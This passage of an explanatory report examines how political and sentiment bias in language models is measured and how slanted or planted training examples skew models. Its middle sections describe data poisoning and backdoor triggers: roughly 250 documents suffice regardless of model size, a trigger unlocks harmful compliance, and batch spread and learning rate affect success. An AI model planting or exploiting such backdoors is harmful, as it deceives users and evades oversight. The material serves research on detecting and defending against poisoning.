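Röttger and several of his co-authors later built a test along those lines, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), from 1.77 million requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), and combining every version with every template gives about 2.5 million prompts.

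A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorts the resulting texts into five categories from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth for refusals. To choose this judge, the researchers labelled 500 texts and tested 13 models on them. Llama scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook support for opposition. This judge would therefore detect a switch between support and opposition more easily than a change from mostly to wholly critical texts.

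When requests were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was positive or negative rather than neutral. Requests for a positive or negative text can expose a slant that neutral requests miss. On 77 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually added some criticism when users asked for a positive text. A model that has learned to write negatively about one politician might likewise add objections when a user requests a tribute.

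IssueBench covers writing tasks in English and the models of late 2024. It doesn't test factual questions or long conversations. But researchers can add new issues, so a study of one politician could insert the politician's name into a thousand or more templates. These prompts would vary far more than a few dozen questions from a single program.

### Evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic

Two large developers have published tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, the test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics and rates answers on five kinds of bias. According to MediaPost, the three most common were giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side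 where several are warranted, and using language that amplifies the user's slant. Refusing political requests and dismissing the user's view were rare.

OpenAI assessed its own models and found that they stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's summary in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. OpenAI also found that GPT-5's measured bias was 30% lower than that of earlier models.

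OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. If that is a share of all responses, including recipes, code and homework, the share among answers to political questions could be many times higher. Similarly, biased examples could be a small share of all the training data but a much larger share of the examples on their topic.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the paper, read closely, did not fit OpenAI's language of objectivity. Several of the five measures concern how the model treats the user, such as whether it amplifies the user's slant. A model could do well on those measures and still choose facts unfavourable to one side. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI calls political bias an open research problem. The industry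 has no agreed definition of it.

Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and it described its method in November 2025. The method uses *paired prompts*, two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and checks whether the model treats them differently. A hypothetical pair is a request to argue for stricter gun laws and a request to argue against them. If the model writes three confident paragraphs for one and a hedged summary for the other, it has favoured one side.

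With pairing, testers don't have to decide what a neutral essay on gun laws would look like, because they compare the two answers with each other. But pairing detects unequal treatment only on the subjects in the test. If a few dozen examples had turned a model against one mayor, it could still get an excellent score on either company's test if that mayor wasn't included.

### How many answers are enough?

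Suppose a model gives negative answers to 10% of 200 questions before training and 13% afterwards. For two independent samples of size $n$, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the random error in it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}+\frac{0.13\times0.87}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than the shift. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9, so the rise cannot be distinguished from noise. With 2,000 answers per model, the standard error drops to 1.0 point and the interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a rise of about 5. A study would need nearly 1,800 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 13%. The jump from 0% to 44.5% for Biden was large enough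 that 200 answers were more than enough to detect it.

If both models answer the same questions, researchers can measure the shift more precisely by counting the answers that changed. If eight of the 200 answers turned negative and two changed the other way, the net rise is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. The evidence for a shift is then stronger, but still not quite conclusive.

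Asking each of 200 questions ten times does not give 2,000 independent answers. Repetition averages out the randomness in how the model writes, but the result still depends on those 200 questions. The formula also does not account for chance in training. A second model trained on the same data in a different order could be more or less negative, and measuring that difference requires repeated training runs.

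Testing many contrast topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37%. A single contrast topic that barely reaches significance is therefore weak evidence that a slant has spread.

### What an imperfect judge does to the numbers

More answers do not correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the truly negative answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true negative-response rate is $p$, the judge reports

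$$0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85\,p$$

| True negative-response rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

A true rise from 10% to 30% appears as a rise from 13.5% to 30.5%, or 17 points instead of 20. The measured shift is always 0.85 times the true shift. Researchers who know the two error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85. The correction also widens the margin of error, so it doesn't make a small shift easier to detect.

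It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate before and after training. Suppose training leaves the true rate at 10% but makes the model's style drier, and the judge now wrongly flags 8% of the other answers. The reported rate rises from 13.5% to 16.2% although the model's sentiment hasn't changed. If training instead teaches the model a subtle slant that the judge often misses, the reported shift is too small. To check for these errors, people need to label a sample of answers from the model before and after training.

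Yan and colleagues' judge flagged none of ordinary Alpaca's 200 answers about Biden as negative, so its rate of false flags on answers of that kind was probably below 1.5%. This result doesn't show how many negative answers the judge would miss.

An LLM judge may also have a slant, perhaps learned from the same web text as the model it is rating. If the judge overrates a politician by a constant amount, comparing average scores before and after training cancels the error. Counting the answers that score below zero is less reliable, because the judge may give 0 to an answer that deserves −1, both before and after training, and so leave it out of the count. Using judges from several developers helps only if they don't share the same slant. Another approach is to look for persona vectors, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that go with a trait.

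### Where is neutral?

A negative-response rate does not measure how far scores have moved. Suppose a model's answers all drop from +4 to +1. The model has become much less positive about the subject, but its negative-response rate is still 0%. If the answers all drop from 0 to −1, a third of that distance, the rate rises from 0% to 100%. Reporting the average score or the whole distribution alongside the rate avoids this problem.

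A score of zero on a judge's scale may not match what readers would call neutral. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discuss contentious topics. That agreement gives some support to using people from both parties as a reference, though their perceptions don't measure accuracy either.

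IssueBench compares the texts models write with public opinion. For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues subtracted the share of texts against a position from the share in favour, and did the same with votes by self-identified Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models' texts leaned clearly against it (−0.51 to −0.47). The models' scores were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. However, the voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics. A model that matched public opinion could also still be inaccurate.

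To show that training made a model more negative about Biden, researchers need only compare it with the same model before training or with a control. They need an outside standard to claim that either model is biased, or that removing the shift has made the model fair.

### When an average hides the shift

Yan and colleagues found a 44.5-point rise for Biden, but the average rise across Biden and the nine contrast topics is 4.7 points. If Biden were one of 100 topics and the other 99 didn't change, the average would rise by 0.4 points, which a developer would probably dismiss.

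Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. On the Political Compass Test, a model that moves left on taxes and right on trade may end up where it began on the economic axis. Averaging the absolute size of the changes would reveal the movement, but a large shift on one topic would still be diluted by smaller changes on the others.

Reporting every topic separately solves the dilution problem but produces more false alarms. If each of 100 topics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look suspicious when nothing has happened. A developer can retest those five with new questions and many more answers, and a shift like the one for Biden would still appear. Testing this way can only detect shifts on the listed topics, and someone who plants biased examples can choose a target that is not on the list.

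## What decides how strongly a skew takes hold?

Training on the same hundred hostile answers about a politician can turn one model sharply against him and barely affect another. Model size may be one reason, and the amount of other text in the training data may be another. Published results on the effect of that other text appear to contradict each other.

### Do larger models learn more of the slant?

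Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest test of model size in their accidental-skew experiment, described in a 2024 paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in April 2025. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model trained on 5,000 examples. Between 0% and 2% of these (at most 100) were hostile answers about Joe Biden, and the rest were passages from books.

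Claude 3 wrote the hostile answers in the style of a Fox News personality, so they were much blunter than the ones Yan and colleagues used. One contrasted Trump's decisiveness with a Biden who "seems lost".

The models already differed in how they wrote about Biden, so Bowen and colleagues measured the change in each model's bias score (−1 to +1, with +1 the most hostile). A model that scores −0.3 before fine-tuning and 0.5 afterwards has a "learned" score of 0.8. They then related this learned score to model size:

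$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \gamma_{\text{share}} + \beta \log N$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, and $\beta$ is the effect of model size. The other two terms account for differences between model series and between shares of hostile examples, so $\beta$ mostly reflects comparisons such as a small Llama 3.1 against a large one. The researchers estimated $\beta$ after each epoch, or pass over the data.

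| Epochs | Effect of size ($\beta$) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this far from zero if size made no difference. Size had no clear effect after one epoch but had a clear one after five. The estimate nearly doubled, but that increase is well within the margin of error, so the table is weak evidence that repetition makes size matter more.

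Model size has a modest effect. Assuming the regression uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.09 to the learned score, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.17. Going from 1.5 to 72 billion weights adds about 0.15, on a scale two units wide.

Part of the effect of model size may reflect better writing, since larger models tend to write more specific and persuasive answers, and those qualities raise a hostile answer's score. For an answer rated 2 out of 5 for favourability, raising both the specificity and persuasiveness ratings from 3 to 4 increases the score from 0.3 to 0.4, which is about the same as the regression estimate for a tenfold increase in model size.

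Yan and colleagues' negative-response rate doesn't have this problem. It also rose slightly with model size in their LoRA runs, and Wan and colleagues' results on model size were mixed.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two explanations for why larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster. One is that larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something. The other is that fine-tuning may strip away their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. If it is equally strong for both, the loss of safety training isn't needed to explain it.

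There is a hint in their own data. When they trained the same models to comply with harmful requests, the effect of size was 0.063 (p = 0.001), on a scale only half as wide. But that scale measures something different, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also became significantly biased against Biden when fine-tuned, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score after five epochs. The regression can't include these models because OpenAI does not disclose their sizes, but the results show that being among the most capable models of 2024 did not protect a model from acquiring the bias.

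### Gemma 2 shows the opposite trend

Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less of the slant than smaller ones. After five epochs, a tenfold increase in size lowered the learned score by about 0.3 (the estimated effect of size was −0.141).

Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series is usually extreme partly by chance. They therefore used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and −0.141 is the corrected figure. With the same method, they estimated a probability above 99.9% that the trend is truly negative. A different correction gave a 95% interval from −0.224 to −0.058.

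Gemma 2 also weakened the overall result. Without it, the effect of size was significant after every epoch, including the first.

The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion weights, may be unusually susceptible, in which case the larger ones may have no special resistance for developers to copy. The 2-billion-weight model learned more of the undesirable behaviour than other models of similar size. The 24 models tested come from eight series, about three per series, so one unusual model can determine a series' trend. The researchers also mention *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause.

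### Does size still matter when biased examples are rare?

The lowest nonzero share of biased examples that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, but real datasets may contain a far smaller share. In an exploratory analysis, they checked whether larger models' greater tendency to pick up the skew shrinks as the share falls. It did after one epoch (p = 0.018), but from the third epoch on it grew as the share fell (p = 0.024 after five epochs).

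The later result implies that the effect of model size was about 0.09 higher when the share of biased examples was 0.5% than when it was 2%. That difference is more than twice the average effect of size. One possible reason is that 100 blunt examples, repeated five times, are enough to skew models of any size, while with 25 examples the models that learn faster still pick up more of the skew.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found a similar pattern in preferences between rival companies. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were slanted, every model from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights moved towards the favoured company by 19 to 21 percentage points. At 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest. (After instruction tuning, the larger models kept less of the shift.)

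However, the researchers gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so at the same share of slanted text, the largest model trained on 20 times as many slanted tokens as the smallest. Its larger shift could be due mostly to those extra tokens rather than to its size.

Bowen and colleagues kept every dataset in their experiment at 5,000 examples, so going from 25 hostile examples to 100 raised both the number and the share fourfold. To separate the effects of number and share, researchers have to change the amount of other text.

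### 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, again giving larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through that text. With some variation in the amount of ordinary text and three runs of each configuration, they trained 72 models.

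Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare string of characters and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever that string appeared. Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while planting 100 failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold drop, but their effect was about the same. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to tamper with because their datasets are so big.

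Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when three invented Latin words followed the request. Raising the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed to teach this behavior.

They also trained GPT-3.5 to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these runs in a formula, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of planted examples:

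$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more planted examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data but give different predictions outside the tested range.

A rare phrase triggered each of these behaviours, none of which was an opinion. Ordinary training text does not contain that phrase, so a developer cannot teach the model a normal continuation by adding more of that text. Ordinary text about a public figure, however, gives the model many other ways to continue after his name.

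In the Llama experiment, for every harmful request with the trigger, the researchers included one without it, paired with a refusal. They kept this ratio the same as they enlarged the dataset, adding only harmless, unrelated examples. The results are good evidence that unrelated text does not dilute a triggered behaviour, but they do not show what related text would do.

### Evidence that the share matters

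*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of a covert sentiment effect depended on the share of altered examples in the dataset, not their number. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which adding clean data strengthened a covert effect instead of weakening it.

The experiment on company preferences is more relevant to ordinary slanted text, because the slant was visible in the text and the experiment used no trigger phrase. Its models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of slanted tokens can be calculated.

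| Model | Slanted share | Slanted tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million weights | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

In the first two rows, the share of slanted tokens differs tenfold, but their number is nearly the same and the shifts are close. In the last two, the model with the lower share shifted less. Overall, the number of slanted tokens predicts the shift better than the share does. But the model with the lower share is always much larger, and it may make up for the dilution by learning more from each example.

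### An illustration with pseudo-examples

The number and share of biased examples can both matter if the strength of the skew depends on the amount of text on the same topic. The following calculation illustrates this idea, but it is not a published theory of how language models learn.

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model writes about a topic as if it had already seen a certain number of examples on it, 10% of them negative. Call these *pseudo-examples*. They stand for everything the model has learned about the topic so far. Fine-tuning adds real examples to the pile, and the model's negative-response rate is the negative share of the whole pile:

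$$\text{negative-response rate} = \frac{0.10\,m + k + 0.10\,b}{m + k + b}$$

Here $m$ is the number of pseudo-examples, $k$ is the number of slanted examples (all negative), and $b$ is the number of balanced examples on the topic (10% negative). Statisticians use the same rule to update an estimated proportion when new data arrive.

An obscure mayor might have 20 pseudo-examples and a famous president 500, with 10% of each set slanted. Adding 50 slanted examples raises the slanted share to (2 + 50) / 70, or 74%, for the mayor, but only to (50 + 50) / 550, or 18%, for the president.

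| Added in fine-tuning | Topic with 20 pseudo-examples | Topic with 500 pseudo-examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| 50 slanted examples | 74% | 18% |
| 50 slanted and 100,000 unrelated examples | 74% | 18% |
| 50 slanted and 200 balanced examples | 27% | 16% |

Balanced text on the topic dilutes the skew, but unrelated text does not, because it does not appear in the formula. A rare trigger phrase has almost no pseudo-examples and no balanced examples, so only the number of planted examples matters, as Souly and colleagues found. For a well-known person, the outcome depends first on how the number of slanted examples compares with the number of pseudo-examples. Once new examples about the person greatly outnumber the pseudo-examples, it depends on what share of the new examples is slanted.

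### Testing the illustration

Yan and colleagues varied the numbers of both slanted and balanced examples about Biden, so their results can test the rule. The rule fails in its simplest form. Ordinary Alpaca gave no negative answers about Biden, and 26 slanted examples raised the rate to 26%. If every slanted example counts as negative, that rate implies 74 pseudo-examples, none of them negative. The rule then predicts 41% for 52 slanted examples, which is about right, but 88% for 520, when the observed rate was 44.5%.

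The slanted examples were mild, however, and the model that wrote them was negative on only 44% of the test requests. Counting each slanted example as 0.44 of a negative one reduces the number of pseudo-examples to 18. The table uses that value throughout and assumes that none of the balanced examples were negative.

| Slanted examples | Balanced examples | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
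| 26 | 0 | 26% (used to set the value) | 26% |
| 52 | 0 | 33% | 40% |
| 260 | 0 | 41% | 44.5% |
| 520 | 0 | 43% | 44.5% |
| 1,040 | 0 | 43% | 44.5% |
| 260 | 130 | 28% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 260 | 21% | 21.5% |
| 260 | 390 | 17% | 14.5% |
| 260 | 520 | 14% | 13.0% |

The rule's largest error is 7 points, for 52 examples, which is about the margin of error for 200 test answers. The rule predicts the effect of the balanced examples well, although they weren't used to set the value of 18. With the same value, it also predicts the results for OpenAI and abortion at 520 examples to within about 2 points, but with that many examples the prediction depends almost entirely on how negative the examples were.

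In the experiment by Min and colleagues, 100 examples made 73% to 88% of answers about a public figure negative. If all the examples count as negative and the models gave almost no negative answers before training, this corresponds to 14 to 37 pseudo-examples, which is similar to the earlier values.

The pretraining text presumably mentions Biden in a vast number of documents, yet they carried no more weight than 18 fine-tuning examples. The slanted examples came last, were repeated and had the same form as the test requests, so each probably counted for much more than a web page. Counting documents therefore doesn't give the number of pseudo-examples. To find it, a developer would have to train a model on a few slanted examples and measure how far its sentiment shifts.

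Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the on-topic share directly, but for facts rather than sentiment. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The false version of each fact (a tiger instead of a cheetah) appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples.

| Share of false examples | False answers afterwards |
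|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

With this much new text on each fact, the pseudo-examples should hardly matter, so the rule predicts that the rate of false answers will equal the share of false examples. The observed rates are lower, but typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. Without those answers, the rates are roughly 10%, 40–45% and 80–90%, fairly close to the prediction for the first three shares.

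The way the models changed is a worse fit for a rule that averages examples, which predicts gradual change. Churina and colleagues found that the preference for the true answer often held steady for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly. Many separate flips could still add up to a smooth average across 52 facts, so the rule may describe the overall rate but be wrong about any single fact.

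### Where the illustration fails

The rule gives the first few examples the largest effect, but some behaviours appear only after a minimum number of examples. If 250 planted documents made a model produce gibberish 90% of the time, the rule would predict 78% for 100 documents, but Souly and colleagues saw no successful attack with 100. Yan and colleagues taught Alpaca to insert a pointless line of code, which also began to appear only at around 260 examples.

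A model would almost never produce gibberish or pointless code without being trained to. It might already write a critical sentence about a president, though, which could be why 26 examples were enough to shift its sentiment.

In the same coding experiment, ordinary examples diluted the effect more than the rule predicts. Without Alpaca's 131 ordinary Python examples, 29.3% of programs contained the line. From that rate, the rule predicts 25.5% with the examples included, but the observed rate was 17.1%.

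The division into related and unrelated text is also too sharp, since slanted answers to random requests had some effect on Alpaca's answers about Biden. A better rule would weight each example by how closely it resembles the test request. The original rule gives unrelated text no role, so it can't explain the covert effects either.

The number of pseudo-examples also depends on the training method. When Yan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Alpaca on the same 520 slanted examples, it was negative about Biden 33.0% of the time with LoRA and 44.5% of the time when they trained all the weights. Under the rule, that means about 170 pseudo-examples with LoRA and 18 with all the weights trained, although the model's earlier knowledge of Biden was the same. The 65-billion-weight model, also trained with LoRA, was negative 40.5% of the time, which means about 45 pseudo-examples. This fits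 Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more of a slant, but the difference between 33.0% and 40.5% could be noise.

### Repetition

Bowen and colleagues' smallest dose was 25 hostile examples, repeated over five epochs for a total of 125 exposures. Repetition should strengthen a slant because it gives all the new examples, both slanted and balanced, more weight relative to what the model learned earlier. Each further exposure probably adds less than the one before, because the loss on an example falls as the model gets better at predicting it, and a smaller loss produces a smaller correction.

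The sentiment studies provide little direct evidence on how the number of epochs affects the strength of a skew, because none of them varied only the number of epochs. Yan and colleagues trained their larger Alpaca for more epochs but at a lower learning rate. Bowen and colleagues scored their models after every epoch, but they lowered the learning rate steadily to zero during training, so later epochs also had smaller steps.

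Churina and colleagues stated each fact in many wordings and styles. When all the text was false, a clear shift appeared after roughly 100,000 tokens, or about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Varied wording may well teach a model more than identical copies, but they did not compare the two.

### Learning rate

A higher learning rate lets each example change the model more. Souly and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and the trigger for German answers, using 1,000 examples in total and a single epoch. Reaching a success rate above 80% took 20 planted examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as large.

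Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of examples needed only 4.5-fold, but that is still a much larger effect than adding clean data has. A figure such as "250 documents" or "26 examples" therefore holds only for the training settings behind it. None of these studies ran a comparable test for sentiment, where the size of the effect could be different.

### The order of the examples

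When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to learn a triggered behaviour, planted examples worked best if they were spread evenly through the training data. The effect of examples placed at the beginning mostly wore off during the ordinary training that followed. Examples placed at the end worked if there were at least 100, but 20 were too few. When the researchers lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, as many developers do, examples placed there had little effect because each update changed the model very little.

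Spreading planted examples across batches also seems to matter. Training usually updates the weights once per batch. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues found that packing many planted examples into each batch raised the number needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a behaviour, and that planted examples have less effect when they share a batch.

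In these tests, biased examples had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly through training. Developers normally shuffle their data, which produces that spread, so a company that accidentally collects a block of one-sided articles will tend to distribute them in the way most likely to pass on their slant to the model.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters how far pretraining has gone. Souly and colleagues took three versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and near the end. They trained each one on planted text at the same learning rate, and all three learned the trigger after about four batches.

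*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity did change during pretraining and also depended on model size. That study measured how much the planted text harmed a model's predictions on clean text, whereas Souly and colleagues measured whether the trigger worked, so both results could be right. Both studies used gibberish or a switch of language, and neither tested whether a one-sided article has more influence early or late in pretraining.

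## Does the model exaggerate the bias in its data or only reproduce it?

*Bias amplification* occurs when a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. Whether a model has amplified a bias depends on which figure researchers use to describe the data. In Yan and colleagues' Biden experiment, Alpaca appears to have multiplied the bias hundreds of times by one figure and to have picked up less than half of it by another.

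### Three comparisons for the same answers

When slanted examples made up 0.05% of the training data, 26% of Alpaca's answers about Biden were negative, which is 520 times the slanted examples' share of the data. When they made up 1%, 44.5% of the answers were negative, or 44.5 times their share.

The ratio fell by more than 90% while the model became more negative, so it can't measure how much the model exaggerates. Part of the fall occurs because no model can give more than 100% negative answers, which limits the ratio to 2,000 when biased examples make up 0.05% of the training data and to 100 when they make up 1%. The ratio also divides a share of answers about Biden by a share of training examples on all topics, including recipes and Python, so it compares unlike things.

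Dividing by the on-topic share avoids this mismatch. In Yan and colleagues' data, 79% of the Biden examples were slanted at the smaller dose and 99% at the larger one, so by that standard the model showed less slant than its data.

However, the slanted examples were mild. They were written by text-davinci-003, and 44% of that model's test answers were negative. If only 44% of the examples were negative too, the last two rows of this table give the fairest comparison.

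| | 26 slanted examples | 520 slanted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers after training | 26% | 44.5% |
| Slanted share of the whole dataset | 0.05% | 1% |
| Ratio to that share | 520 | 44.5 |
| Slanted share of the Biden examples | 79% | 99% |
| Ratio to that share | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Estimated negative share of the Biden examples | 35% | 43% |
| Ratio to that share | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The whole-data ratio helps estimate how little text someone would have to plant, but it doesn't measure exaggeration. The on-topic ratio shows whether the model answers every Biden question the way its slanted examples do, but it counts a mild example the same as a harsh one. It also can't show amplification here, because a rate can't rise much above 99%. The last ratio matches the definition of amplification best, but the 44% comes from test answers, and Yan and colleagues did not report ratings of the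 training answers.

The runs with added balanced examples give a similar result. Their negative-response rates were between 0.83 and 1.04 times the estimated negative share of the Biden examples. Alpaca can also be compared with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on all three topics, in both the negative and the positive runs. Alpaca was more slanted in only one of these six cases, negative answers about Biden, by a single answer out of 200. In the other five it was less slanted, by between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points, so neither set of results suggests that the model amplifies the bias.

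### The cooking example

Researchers first measured bias amplification in programs that label pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. They defined the bias of an activity $o$ towards a gender $g$ as that gender's share of the people doing it:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

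Here $c(o,g)$ is the number of pictures that show the activity with a person of that gender. They calculated this share from the training labels ($b^*$) and again from the model's labels for new pictures ($\tilde b$). For each activity, they took the gender with more than half of the training pictures and measured how much its share had grown. The average over all activities is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\;b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\big(\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\big)$$

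where $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ the number of genders, here two.

Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking and 84% of the pictures the model labelled as cooking, an amplification of about 17 percentage points. The 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's share and men's (roughly 67 minus 33 and exactly 84 minus 16), not women's shares before and after. The abstract also describes the first gap as women being "over 33%" more likely than men to be cooking, but they were about twice as likely.

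Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 points. For activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the training pictures, it was 7.2 points. But only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification. In the rest, the skew stayed the same or shrank. On a second dataset, with 66 types of object, the average was 3.6 points and about 66% of the objects showed amplification.

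The task was hard, and the activity model scored only about 24% on a standard accuracy test, so it often got little useful information from the picture itself. A model can then improve its guesses by relying on which things usually appear together, such as women and kitchens.

### From topic to tone, or from tone to topic

Zhao and colleagues start from an activity and count the people doing it. To apply their measure to sentiment, we would start from the negative answers and count how many concern Biden. That count depends heavily on how many Biden questions the researchers asked, so we can learn little about the model from it.

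Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated the two directions. An association between women and painting could lead a model to see painting wherever it sees a woman, or to see a woman wherever it sees painting. In the case of sentiment, a model may become negative when a request names Biden, or it may bring up Biden when a request asks for an example of a failed politician. Nearly all the sentiment experiments test only whether the topic changes the tone. For that direction, the measure is

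$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\big[y_{at}\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\big]$$

$$\Delta_{at}=P(\hat T_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

In a sentiment study, $a$ would be a topic and $t$ a tone, and $\Delta_{at}$ is how often the model uses that tone for that topic minus how often the tone appears with that topic in the data. $y_{at}$ is 1 if the topic and the tone occur together in the data more often than expected by chance, and 0 otherwise. A difference therefore counts as positive if it strengthens the pattern in the data and negative if it weakens it.

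Suppose a dataset has 40 examples about each of two mayors. (The counts for the data are the ones Wang and Russakovsky use for women and men painting, and the model's answers are invented.)

| | Negative in the data | Negative in 40 answers | $\Delta$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor North | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Mayor South | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The average contribution is 0.125, so the model has widened the difference between the mayors. If it had instead become 15 points more negative about both, Mayor South's contribution of −0.15 would cancel the other mayor's, and the total would be zero. A model that becomes more negative about every politician can therefore get a perfect score, which is a good reason to report each topic separately as well.

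The measure also works poorly if the data treat both mayors alike, because there is then no pattern for the model to strengthen. *DPA* (2024) addresses balanced datasets by measuring predictability, or how easily a separate program can guess one attribute from the other. If a program can guess the mayor from the tone of the model's answers, but not from the tone of the training text, the model has introduced a difference. For free text, such measures depend on the sentence encoder, the program that turns sentences into numbers. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that LIC, an earlier measure for picture captions, can give inconsistent results with different encoders.

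Measuring errors about gender separately from errors about objects can change the diagnosis. In Zhao and colleagues' second dataset, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, and in the model's predictions the share rose to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the increase came from how the model judged gender, because it labelled too many of the people with keyboards as men. It labelled keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men, although the increase had seemed to come from predicting keyboards too often for them.

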